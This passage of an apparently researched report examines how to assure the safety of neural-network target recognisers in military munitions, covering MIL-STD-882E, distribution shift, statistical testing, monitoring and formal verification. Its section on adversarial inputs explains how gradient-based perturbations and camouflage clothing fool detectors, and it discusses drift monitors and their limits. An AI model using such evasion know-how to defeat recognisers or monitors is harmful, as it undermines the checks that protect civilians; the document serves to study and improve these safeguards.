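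The recogniser can be tested, but the result is an error rate rather than the pass or fail that a test of the arming rule gives. Engineers can design tests around hazards, such as by placing buses beside tanks or feeding the network damaged camera frames. The standard's guidance also suggests repeating all the tests after a change, which suits a retrained network well. It does not specify an acceptable error rate or how many images a test needs.

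When the network selects targets, the programme cannot finish the code analysis and must record a High risk. Nagy and Sivapragasam similarly write that it would "likely be impossible" to complete the full set of tasks for a learned function that could cause a catastrophic mishap.

### Naval proposals: less control and better data

One naval response is to give the network less control. In *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, Nagy and Miller (2021) argue that code review is impractical for learned functions, so designers should lower the functions' criticality by involving a person. They point out that 90% accuracy may be enough for recommending shoes, but not for distinguishing a missile launcher from a church steeple or a hospital tower.

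Their method, interdependence analysis, breaks a mission into small tasks. Analysts rate the machine's and the person's ability to perform each task on a colour scale from green (reliable) to red (no ability). They then assess whether each partner can observe, predict and direct what the other does. For the example munition, this could show that the operator is supposed to check every target but cannot see the target when smoke blocks the camera.

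Nagy and Miller acknowledge that the colours are subjective. A larger problem is their claim that human involvement resolves the difficulty by removing the need for a code check. Involving a person lowers the index, but the network still makes the same mistakes. The lower index is justified only if the person catches enough of them, and the Patriot crews often had neither the time nor the information to do so.

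Nagy and Sivapragasam add questions about the network itself. They define an "AI type" function as one built from approximations, such as simulated data, or from a sample of the situations it may encounter. Developers of such a function must explain why ordinary code would be inadequate and why the function needs its proposed degree of autonomy. If it will run without outside checks, they must also document its weaknesses, where the training data came from and whether an independent party will review the data.

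The paper then looks at how bad input might affect the network. If the munition's video link sometimes drops part of a frame, reviewers would ask whether the training images should include damaged frames, whether the team can find or create enough of them, and whether the damage in them is realistic. Safety engineers can put these specific questions to a developer instead of raising a general concern about data quality.

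The paper tests its approach on a fictional "sandbox" programme assembled from real naval research. Two robots carry hazardous packages to one recipient, and a neural network identifies that person from the side. Delivering to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap, so the robots are a reasonable stand-in for a weapon that must recognise its target.

But the worked subsystem analysis covers a much simpler part of the programme, a Naïve Bayes classifier that uses 17 attributes to choose among five classes. This type of classifier combines separate pieces of evidence by multiplying probabilities. The authors chose it to keep attention on their method rather than on complex algorithms. The example therefore shows how to fill in the tables, but not whether the method finds dangerous errors in an image-recognition network.

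*Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (Nagy, 2022) turns the questions into contract requirements. The paper calls confidence in training data the "Achilles heel" of buying an AI-based system and proposes a separate AI Development Plan. Contractors would have to justify using AI, describe how they built the data sets, report measurements, show that they are ready for testing and identify classes with few or no examples. For the munition, identifying those classes could reveal that the data set has 80,000 pictures of tanks but only 40 of armoured ambulances.

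MIL-STD-882E makes only its definitions and general requirements mandatory by default, so a programme must name each additional task in the contract. If the contract doesn't require records of the training data, the government may receive a working network without the information it needs to review it.

*Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) reports that by 2023 the naval work had grown into fourteen level-of-rigor tasks for AI. They cover requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. Which tasks apply to a function depends on how much confidence is required in it.

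Green also describes proposals to analyse the data set as a possible source of hazards. One borrows a method from hardware engineering, in which engineers list the ways a part can fail and trace the effects of each. In a data set, a failure might be burnt-out tanks labelled as working ones, and the effect would be munitions wasted on wrecks, perhaps with rescuers nearby. This gives safety engineers a reason to examine the data before training begins, when mistakes are easier to correct. They may need help, since Green lists the safety workforce's limited understanding of machine learning as a problem.

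None of these naval works reports a trial on an actual weapon programme. Green's summary of the fourteen tasks illustrates them with delivery robots and route planners.

### The Army's adapted risk assessment

*Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, by Mutuel of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command safety office, proposes adding system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to the existing process. STPA starts with the whole operation and looks for unsafe commands and interactions, including those that occur when every part works as designed.

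Analysts begin by listing the losses that matter to the people involved, including civilians. They then map who or what controls each part of the system, identify commands that could be unsafe, and work out how they might occur. A command can be unsafe in four ways, shown here for the munition's dive.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The system does not give it | The munition ignores a tank that is about to fire on friendly troops |
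| The system gives it in the wrong situation | The munition dives on an ambulance |
| The timing or order is wrong | The dive begins after the tank has moved next to a bus |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The dive continues after the operator aborts |

Each row can become a requirement and a test. The method could also have drawn attention to the danger of the order to make Patriot launchers "ready".

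Mutuel also identifies points in a model's life where safety engineers should be involved. They would help define the safety data, keep training separate from testing, limit how developers shrink a finished model, check how the system enforces its operational domain, and monitor it in use. Much of this overlaps with the naval proposals, but the Army approach focuses more on what happens after deployment.

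The Army has used the method in development work. Mutuel reports that an analysis within its future vertical lift effort, which develops new military aircraft and related systems, found missing interfaces and produced test cases that spanned several disciplines. The analysis included missions supported by a planned scout helicopter, which the Army cancelled in February 2024. The Army's work is better evidence of practical use than the naval sandbox. However, Mutuel doesn't say how many problems the analysis found or compare the method with the usual one, and the reported benefits concern connections between systems, not errors in a trained network.

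The command has also begun updating its own software safety regulation for applications that contain AI. Mutuel considers STPA a promising approach but "not a complete solution."

### A revision still unfinished

Air Force Materiel Command drafted a successor, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021. The draft's cover letter, which Green quotes, called existing guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking". The draft included AI in the software safety process and defined some tasks for contractors, but its AI criticality matrix and index were still under development.

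The example munition's network is difficult to review because reviewers can't read its rules. Once its weights are fixed, the network can still be fully deterministic, giving the same picture the same score every time. The cover letter therefore gave an incomplete explanation when it attributed part of the problem to the end of "deterministic software".

In February 2021, defence standardisation officials decided to set up a joint working group, which also considered replacing the standard. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports that the group identified 31 possible non-government standards and found only one worth evaluating in full. The group rejected it in December 2022, partly because it gave too little guidance on analysing hardware, software and people and did not require a fixed risk matrix.

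A Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm led to Change 1 in September 2023. The plan called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider features such as the ability to abort an attack after launch or adjust the size of an explosion. Hales lists amendments that include a definition of civilian harm and an instruction to document related requirements, but no changes to the software tables. Engineers therefore have a clearer duty to consider the school bus, but no new method for judging the network that might select it as a target.

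According to DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), a technical group has since identified 62 gaps in the standard. DeLuca and Vega do not break this total down by subject, so it does not show how much of the work concerns machine learning. If officials approved a revision, the Air Force would publish it as MIL-STD-882F and then plan another, MIL-STD-882G.

The Pentagon does not appear to have issued MIL-STD-882F by mid-2026. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) still listed MIL-STD-882E Change 1 as the current version in June 2026. The Department of the Air Force's safety supplement *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), dated 1 May, also refers to MIL-STD-882E.

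### Whether more rigor means fewer errors

There is a good practical case for extending the existing standard, because contractors already know its hazard records, reviews and procedures for accepting risk. Nagy and Sivapragasam found that engineers could assign severity, control category and index to a learned function in the usual way, so the difficulty begins only with the tasks that follow. Borrowing from other standards also has precedent. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes using an automotive safety standard alongside MIL-STD-882E, which it finds offers too few specific ways to reduce risk.

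The main objection is that completing the tasks does not measure how the network behaves. Two teams could finish all fourteen naval tasks with the same index and equally complete files, yet one team's recogniser might mistake a civilian lorry for an armoured vehicle one time in 50 and the other's one time in 10,000.

The standard's optional guidance for rating software defects has a similar weakness, because it counts safeguards and does not account for how often the network is wrong. A defect is High if no independent safeguard remains between it and a catastrophic mishap, Serious if one safeguard or human action remains, Medium if two remain and Low if three remain. A misclassification by either recogniser would therefore be High when the munition selects its own targets and Serious when an operator's check is the only protection.

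That makes sense for a hand-written program, since engineers can usually find and remove a known defect. Retraining a network may correct one error and introduce another, so some errors will probably remain however carefully the team works. How often they occur then matters as much as the number of safeguards.

A programme could make a maximum error rate, under stated conditions, part of its safety-specific testing without waiting for MIL-STD-882F. Under the current standard, software risk assessment cannot rely "solely" on severity and probability, which leaves room for a measured error rate as additional evidence. Representative numerical data are also generally preferred to descriptive estimates of how often a mishap will occur.

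The tasks would still be needed to make that number credible. A recogniser can score well because its test pictures closely resemble its training pictures, and only a review of the data would reveal the resemblance.

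## What testing can show about a target recogniser

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target recogniser that worked well when conditions were perfect. It first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a second sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and Simpson said it was right about 25% of the time on that data.

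The 90% in the headline of Defense One's report, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, describes the program's confidence in answers that were mostly wrong, not an earlier test score. Simpson said the program was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

Simpson blamed the training data. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it's impossible to tell from the episode which change mattered most. The episode is also known from one officer's spoken account, with no published number of trials. Later experiments have measured similar drops under more controlled conditions.

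### Three kinds of distribution shift

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of distribution shift, which is a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. In the table, x is a picture, y is its correct label, and p(y|x) is the probability of a label given the picture.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example for the munition |
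|---|---|---|
| Covariate | p(x) changes, but p(y\|x) stays the same | Snow covers the tanks |
| Label | p(y) changes, but p(x\|y) stays the same | The munition flies over a road where nearly all the traffic is civilian |
| Concept | p(y\|x) changes | An army turns one type of troop carrier into an ambulance, so the same picture needs a new label |

More pictures of snow may help with the first problem but will not help with the third, because the network cannot detect that a vehicle's use has changed unless something in the picture shows it.

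### How far accuracy falls

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested how a new location affects the recognition of 40 civilian vehicle models in radar images. A network trained on images from two simple scenes identified the correct vehicle model in 96.8% of the images held back from those scenes, but in 22.8% of images from three new, cluttered scenes. Random guessing would be correct 2.5% of the time.

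Part of the explanation is that a network can learn to recognise the ground around a vehicle instead of the vehicle itself. Shaya trained and tested networks on images with the vehicle blacked out. When the training and test images came from the same scenes, the networks still identified the correct vehicle model 63.3% of the time. On MSTAR, an older collection of images of ten military vehicles, they were correct 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

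In the new scenes, the background reduced the network's accuracy. Showing the network only a square around each vehicle raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%. Most of the loss remained, but the background may account for some of that too, because the square still included some ground.

Changing the viewing angle also reduced accuracy sharply. With the same amount of training data each time, average accuracy was 57% when the radar's downward viewing angle differed from the nearest training angle by 15 degrees, 39% when it differed by 30 degrees and 26% when it differed by 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) had already found this weakness in published methods, which averaged 98.15% at a viewing angle of 30 degrees but only 76.32% at 45 degrees.

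Shaya's most worrying result is that adding training images of some vehicles at a new angle can make a network worse at recognising the others. At a 45-degree gap, accuracy was 22.4% when the network had no training images of any vehicle at the new angle. When it had such images for 30 models but not for the other ten, its accuracy on those ten fell to 9.0%, and it mistook 89.5% of their images for one of the 30. Shaya suggests that the network learned to treat the look of the angle as a clue to the vehicle's model. If the example munition's engineers collected overhead pictures of every tank but none of school buses, the same effect could make the recogniser more likely to mistake a bus seen from above for a tank.

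These experiments cover only part of a recogniser's job. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) divides the job into detection, which finds possible targets in a large scene, and classification, which identifies their type. Shaya's networks only had to classify, because each image already contained one vehicle.

Camouflage causes similar trouble for cameras. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles. They scored it by mean average precision, which measures how accurately it identifies and locates vehicles on a scale from 0 to 100. The score fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Adding training pictures with computer-generated camouflage raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9 without lowering it on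 uncamouflaged ones. The photographs were mostly close-ups from the ground, so the exact figures may not apply to a munition's camera.

Some designs lose much less accuracy than others on data that differ from their training data. *SULAND v2* (2026) compared landmine detectors for drones and ground robots, and all of them lost accuracy on such data. The steadiest fell only from 0.880 to 0.799 on a scale from 0 to 1. A buyer who compared the detectors only on familiar data would not learn which was steadiest.

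### Inputs designed to fool the network

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to make a model give a wrong answer. A recogniser that copes with shifted data can still fail on such inputs. DEVCOM Armaments Center's *Application of Traditional Materiel Release Process to DoD Ethical Principles of AI* (2023), a US Army briefing, uses "robustness" for coping with shifted data and "resilience" for overcoming an adversary's attacks.

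The single neuron from the training example shows how an attack works. After its training step, it gave the tank a score of 0.59 × 1 − 0.02 × 2 = 0.55, just above the threshold of 0.5. Anyone who knows the weights can see that changing the first input moves the score about 30 times as much as changing the second by the same amount. Lowering the first input from 1 to 0.9 reduces the score to 0.49, and the neuron no longer reports a target.

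A picture has thousands of inputs, so each change can be far smaller. If a neuron takes in 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, then shifting every pixel by 0.005, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the score by 0.5. Attackers can find these changes with the same gradient calculation that developers use in training, applied to the picture instead of the weights. Attackers without access to the weights can often use a similar network to work out the changes.

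An enemy usually can't edit the munition's video, but can change what the camera sees. *VFACamou* (2026) describes a method for designing clothing that hides people from detectors on drones. The pattern is designed to keep working as the drone's distance and angle change, and its colours are matched to the surroundings to deceive human observers as well. In experiments, it significantly lowered the detection rates of several detectors. This matters for a weapon whose safety case relies on a person to catch the network's mistakes, because the clothing is meant to fool both the person and the network.

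Testers learn little about these attacks from ordinary test pictures because hardly any of the pictures contain one. They have to search for weaknesses deliberately. If they find none, the enemy may still find one with a better search.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the recogniser classifies every picture in a test correctly. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, testers need enough trials to make that chance no more than 5%:

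(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for a small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. At 95% confidence, n trials without a failure therefore support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If one trial fails, supporting the same claim takes considerably more trials.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
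|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

The last row is the fuze standard's limit. Fuze designers avoid running three million trials by multiplying the failure rates of independent safety features, but a single neural network has no such features.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made the classic version of this argument for software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They concluded that testing alone can't establish the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. By the formula above, demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on one computer.

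A computer can classify three million pictures quickly, but the formula assumes that each trial is independent, and pictures often are not. Shaya avoided splitting images at random because pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are nearly identical. If testers film 30 vehicles and take 100 frames of each, they have 3,000 pictures. In the worst case, the recogniser gets all the frames of a vehicle right or all of them wrong, so the test has only 30 independent trials. Passing it then supports a failure rate below about 10%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent trials would support.

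The trials must also represent the conditions of use, which an enemy can change. Suppose the recogniser fails on 0.1% of tanks in the open and 40% of tanks under netting, and that 1% of the tanks in the test have nets. Its overall failure rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 40%, or about 0.5%. A large test would measure this rate accurately, but if the enemy then puts nets on every tank, the same recogniser will fail on 40% of them.

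The enemy has good reason to camouflage its tanks once the munition starts destroying them. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. This is a manufacturer's impression rather than a measurement, but it comes from a war in which both sides adapt.

A test result needs to be reported with the conditions of the test. Testers can support a claim such as "fewer than one failure in 1,000 on uncovered vehicles in daylight". Without a proof that covers every possible picture, they can't extend it to whatever an enemy might do next.

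### When few vehicles are targets

Even an accurate error rate can give the wrong impression if targets are rare. Suppose the munition flies over 10,000 vehicles, of which 2% are targets. The recogniser's sensitivity is 95%, so it selects 95% of the targets. Its false-alarm rate is 1%, so it also selects 1% of the other vehicles.

| | Selected | Not selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 190 | 10 | 200 |
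| Other vehicles | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |

Of the 288 vehicles the recogniser selects, 98 are not targets. About a third of its selections are therefore wrong, although it classifies 98.9% of all the vehicles correctly. A recogniser that never selected anything would classify 98% of them correctly.

The result depends heavily on the mix of vehicles. If half of them were targets, the same recogniser would select 4,750 targets and 50 other vehicles, and only about 1% of its selections would be wrong. Developers often use balanced collections like this because they need plenty of examples of each class. Testers can use them to measure sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, but have to recalculate the share of wrong selections for the mix expected in use.

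If only 2% of the vehicles are targets, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 5,000 to keep wrong selections to 1% of all selections. To demonstrate that rate, testers would need to run the recogniser on about 15,000 independent pictures of non-target vehicles without a single false alarm. Alternatively, commanders could use the munition only where most vehicles are likely to be targets. The operational design domain should then state the expected proportion of targets, just as it states the weather.

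Some errors also do more harm than others. The DEVCOM Armaments Center briefing describes a contractor's "safety score" that separately weights correct selections, correct rejections, false alarms and misses, so an attack on an ambulance can count for more than a missed tank. Somebody still has to choose the weights, and a low weight for false alarms could make a dangerous recogniser score well.

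### Two recognisers with the same blind spots

Designers might add a second network and attack only when both agree. If each network wrongly accepts 1% of civilian vehicles and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same vehicle 0.01% of the time. With error rate p and a correlation ρ between the errors, the rate is:

P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

At a correlation of 0.3, the probability that both networks are wrong is 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00307, or about 0.3%. This is lower than the 1% error rate of a single network, but about 30 times higher than if the errors were independent. When one network is wrong, the other is also wrong about 31% of the time.

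Networks can easily share errors because developers train them on the same pictures. Shaya compared a network first trained on ordinary photographs with one first trained on about 180,000 radar images. Despite this difference, both used the background as a clue and did badly in the new scenes, at 22.8% and 16.8%. Shaya did not calculate how often they failed on the same images, so the correlation between their errors is unknown.

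Butler and Finelli raised the same problem for separately written versions of a program. Engineers can't assume the versions fail independently, and showing that they do takes about as much testing as demonstrating the final failure rate directly. For the two networks, ruling out a joint failure rate of 0.01% takes 30,000 independent trials without a joint failure.

A different kind of sensor is more likely to make independent errors. A thermal camera may show that a burnt-out hulk is cold, even if it looks intact to a daylight camera. But smoke or netting can affect both cameras, so testers need to measure joint errors in those conditions too.

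### What Pentagon testers now have to do

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational tests examine whether a system works in realistic use, and live-fire tests examine its lethality and ability to survive attack.

Its most useful requirement is that testers have an independent test set that developers never see and that shares no examples with the other datasets. This set must represent operational conditions, contain examples unlike the training data and allow for faulty inputs. It supplements an ordinary test set, which developers and testers share and which may come from the same population as the training data. In the Air Force case, an independent set could have exposed the problem early, provided somebody had thought to include pictures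 taken from overhead.

The manual also tells testers to examine the model inside the complete system, with its operators, and to consider the effects of compressing it to fit the weapon's own computer. Testers must also account for chance in training, which means the same data can produce different models. Live-fire tests must include attempts to poison the data, evade the model or extract information from it.

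Test organisations are to work with the programme manager on contractual access to the training data, trained weights and details of the training method. This access would help to fill the gap that MIL-STD-882E can leave in training records.

The manual's suggested methods include differential testing, in which testers run similar systems on the same input and investigate any disagreement. If the two correlated networks both wrongly accept the same civilian vehicle, they agree, so testers have no disagreement to investigate. At a correlation of 0.3, differential testing misses about 31% of each network's errors for this reason.

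The manual does not specify how many trials are enough or what error rate is acceptable. It suggests that testers could judge whether a test is adequate by how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the operational environment. Neuron coverage is a less promising measure. It can guide a search for faults, but high coverage is not a good reason to stop testing.

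The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which people supply labelled examples, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. It covers the example munition's recogniser but not a language model that helps choose targets.

The Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, updated to April 2026, lists no replacement for the manual. Guidance for the earlier, developmental stage of testing has grown, with the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025 and a guidebook for autonomous systems that September. Meanwhile, the office that issued the manual has lost most of its authorised civilian posts, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

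### Simulation

Simulation lets testers stage rare or dangerous scenes, such as a school bus driving through a tank battle, and repeat them with small changes. Under the manual, testers should use simulation this way, after checking that it is accurate enough for the purpose. The manual also allows synthetic pictures in the independent test set, but testers must state which data are real.

Simulated images can differ from real ones in ways that affect how well a network performs. *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025) uses a collection of real and simulated radar images of military vehicles. The two kinds of image differ so much that the paper uses the collection to test how well a network handles unfamiliar data.

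Stein and colleagues had similar trouble with generated camouflage. Some edited pictures showed vehicles with missing or enlarged gun barrels. For multi-spectral camouflage, which the image generator reproduced poorly, adding the pictures to the training data lowered the detector's score from 75.4 to 70.9. After the researchers tuned the generator on a few real examples and doubled the share of generated pictures in the training data to 50%, the score rose to 79.8. They could tell which generated pictures helped only because they tested the detector on real photographs.

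A million simulated trials can support a claimed failure rate of three in a million only in the simulator. To apply that rate to the field, testers need enough real trials to show that the recogniser fails on the same kinds of scene in both settings, and about as often.

### Confidence scores and monitoring

A recogniser's confidence score would be useful if it were lowest when the recogniser was wrong. The munition could then refer any vehicle that scored between, say, 0.5 and 0.9 to an operator. For this to work, the scores must be calibrated, so that about 90% of the selections scored at 0.9 are correct. Testers can check calibration, but a good result holds only for data like the test data. In Simpson's example, the program's confidence was high when an operator's help was most needed.

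Shaya proposes a check on viewing angle that does not depend on the network's own confidence estimate. A radar system can measure its viewing angle, compare it with the angles in its reference data, and pass the image to an analyst if the difference is large. The example munition could do the same with its height and camera angle. The check would have caught the change of angle in the Air Force case, but it can't detect a new type of camouflage.

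Other monitors compare incoming pictures with the training data. The manual requires timely detection of such drift and support for switching a system off or returning it to an earlier version. But in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), all the detection methods flagged the change when medical images came from new sites, yet a detected shift did not reliably predict a harmful loss of accuracy. A sensitive monitor could keep aborting attacks that would have gone well, until crews began to ignore it or turn it off.

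Monitors also take time to produce a warning. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that, for drones, evaluators should measure how quickly a detector decides as well as how accurate it is. If a monitor needs four seconds of video, a munition diving at 50 metres per second travels 200 metres before the warning.

It is unclear how consistently the Pentagon monitors its AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The uses in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) ranged from automatic target recognition to AI agents, so those three answers may not concern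 targeting.

### Choosing the figures that look best

A buyer usually sees only the test results that the developer chooses to report. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (Janssens and Middeldorp, 2026) explores what can go wrong in systems that detect hostile drones. It uses "probability hacking" to mean practices that make an accuracy figure untrustworthy, whether or not anyone intends to deceive.

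In the first of two invented scenarios, a start-up wins a contract with good results from both towns and countryside. All its data come from fixed-wing drones, and the system misses a drone with rotors. In the second, an army requires at least 85% accuracy. The manufacturer trains its model only on data from clear weather, and an employee manipulates the figures to reach 85%. The manufacturer then refuses to reveal how it developed the model, citing trade secrets, and the system fails in a hailstorm.

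A developer can produce a misleading accuracy figure without falsifying any results, by reporting only the best one. Suppose a recogniser is 80% accurate and its developer tests it on 20 separate sets of 100 pictures. Each set has about a 13% chance of giving a score of at least 85%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 94%. If the developer reports only the best set, the recogniser will probably appear to meet the army's requirement.

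Janssens and Middeldorp propose that developers register their research design in advance and register any later updates. For the munition, the developer would record which pictures, conditions and measures the test will use before anyone sees the results. The buyer could then ask what happened to the other 19 sets. Registration would also have let the buyers in both scenarios see that the data lacked drones with rotors in one case and bad weather in the other, although they might still have missed it.

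Their scenarios are hypothetical, so they show how the problem could arise but not how common it is. It is also hard to accept their claim that commanders need to be able to trust the system's output "blindly" because nobody can check so much data in real time. The Patriot crews' training encouraged this kind of trust. A better-documented accuracy figure would help a commander decide when to use a system, but would not show that a particular track was hostile.

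### Whether it is enough to beat a human

Supporters of AI-enabled weapons can reply that this standard is too strict. Soldiers also mistake buses for tanks, and older munitions can't distinguish between the two. If a recogniser makes fewer mistakes than whatever it replaces, refusing to use it could lead to avoidable deaths.

This is a strong argument, and it also makes the statistics easier. Suppose human operators choose the wrong vehicle 2% of the time and the recogniser does so 1% of the time. A test needs about 2,300 independent trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 95% confidence level. Running that many trials is expensive, but it is far fewer than three million.

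Published comparisons of target recognisers with human analysts are rough. Air Force Times reports that Maven, a Pentagon system that finds objects in imagery, identified them correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30%. The comparison omits the analysts' accuracy in those conditions, so it can't show whether Maven's disadvantage grew or shrank. The data come from a 2024 Bloomberg report, so they are weak evidence about current models.

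A fair comparison would test human operators and the recogniser on the same scenes, in the proportions found in the field. Each should have the information and time available in a real attack. It would be unfair to test operators on a blurred still image if they would normally have live video and a radio, or to give them ten minutes if the munition has only five seconds to identify a target. If the plan is for an operator to check the recogniser's suggestions, testers should compare an operator using the recogniser with an operator working alone.

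The measure has to suit the weapon that the munition replaces. An artillery shell does not select a vehicle, so it has no rate of wrong selections. Testers could instead compare the two weapons by the expected harm to civilians for each tank destroyed.

The number of attacks also matters. If a human team makes ten attacks a day and gets 5% of them wrong, it attacks the wrong vehicle once every two days. If munitions make 100 attacks a day and get 2% wrong, they attack the wrong vehicle twice a day. Whether the munitions are better overall depends on how many of the extra attacks were worth making.

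Average error rates also don't show whether the same mistake is likely to happen many times at once. Human operators will not all misjudge the same vehicle, because their experience differs. Munitions with the same weights all have the same weaknesses, so one unfamiliar type of bus could cause wrong attacks along a whole front at the same time. Testers should therefore compare recognisers with people under each set of conditions separately, and report the worst result alongside the average.

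## Formal proof for a neural network that avoids collisions

A test of the example munition's recogniser covers only the pictures in the test, whereas a formal proof can cover every input in a stated range because it is derived from the network's arithmetic, not from running examples. The best-known trial of this approach involves a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from hitting other aircraft.

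### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu gives an unmanned aircraft one of five instructions: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system's designers calculated the best instruction for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the table. Seven variables define a situation: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous instruction. The table covers 120 million combinations and holds a score for each of five instructions, which makes 600 million numbers. The original version took up hundreds of gigabytes, and thinning it out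 reduced it to just over 2 gigabytes, but older certified aircraft computers needed a table smaller than about 120 megabytes.

Neural networks reduced the storage needed by a factor of 1,000. The later design uses 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous instructions and nine values of the time until separation is lost. Each network takes the other five facts as inputs, has 300 neurons in its hidden layers and produces five scores.

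The compression is inexact. Julian and colleagues' first network matched 90–94% of the table's turn instructions. It outperformed the table on most measures in simulation, but engineers could not assume that what they knew about the table was also true of the network.

ACAS Xu suits formal proof because its inputs are a few physical quantities and the table provides a reference answer. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) calls it a standard for verifying neural networks. Collision avoidance is a civil-style function, but it is much more like steering a munition than recognizing the munition's target.

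### How a verifier works

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network, namely that whenever the inputs meet one condition, the outputs meet another. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives ten such properties for ACAS Xu. One requires that "clear of conflict" never have the best score when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and approaching almost head-on, with both aircraft flying fast.

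The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input that meets the first condition and breaks the second. If it can show that none exists, the property holds for every input in the range.

Verification is difficult because of the max(0, z) step in each neuron, called a rectified linear unit (ReLU). The neuron is active if z is positive and inactive if z is negative. Each case is a linear formula, and standard methods solve systems of these quickly. But which case applies to each neuron isn't known in advance, and 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, a number with 91 digits.

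A network with two neurons is small enough that its properties can be proved by hand. Suppose the example munition has a separate network that steers it back on course. The input x is the course error, from 0 to 4 degrees, and the output y is a turn rate in degrees per second.

```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, x - 2)
y = a - b
```

The requirement is that y never exceeds 2. Since x is never negative, a always equals x, so the proof doesn't need to split a into two cases. The input to b runs from −2 to 2, so b can be active or inactive, and its output lies between 0 and 2. Combining the largest a with the smallest b gives y ≤ 4 − 0 = 4. That bound is too loose to prove the requirement, because a can't be 4 while b is 0.

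The proof has two cases, depending on whether b is active. If b is inactive, x is at most 2 and y = x, so y is at most 2. If b is active, y = x − (x − 2) = 2. The requirement therefore holds for every course error from 0 to 4 degrees, including the infinitely many values that testing would leave unchecked.

A better bound makes even this split unnecessary. Because max(0, z) is never less than z, b is always at least x − 2. Therefore y = x − b ≤ x − (x − 2) = 2, whether or not b is active. The first bound failed because, unlike this one, it did not account for how a and b both depend on x.

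If training had instead produced b = max(0, 0.9x − 1.8), a course error of 4 would give y = 4 − 1.8 = 2.2. The verifier would report x = 4 as a counterexample, and the engineers could retrain the network or limit its output.

### What Reluplex found in 2017

Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, extends a standard method for solving linear problems. It temporarily allows a neuron's output not to match its input, repairs the mismatch, and splits the neuron into two cases only after five repairs. Splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to resolve the rest. Checking the head-on property took about 52,000 splits across 42 networks, or roughly 1,240 per network.

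The table gives the total computing time for each property. The lowest score marks the best instruction.

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower aircraft: the score for "clear" stays below a set value | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 | 110 |
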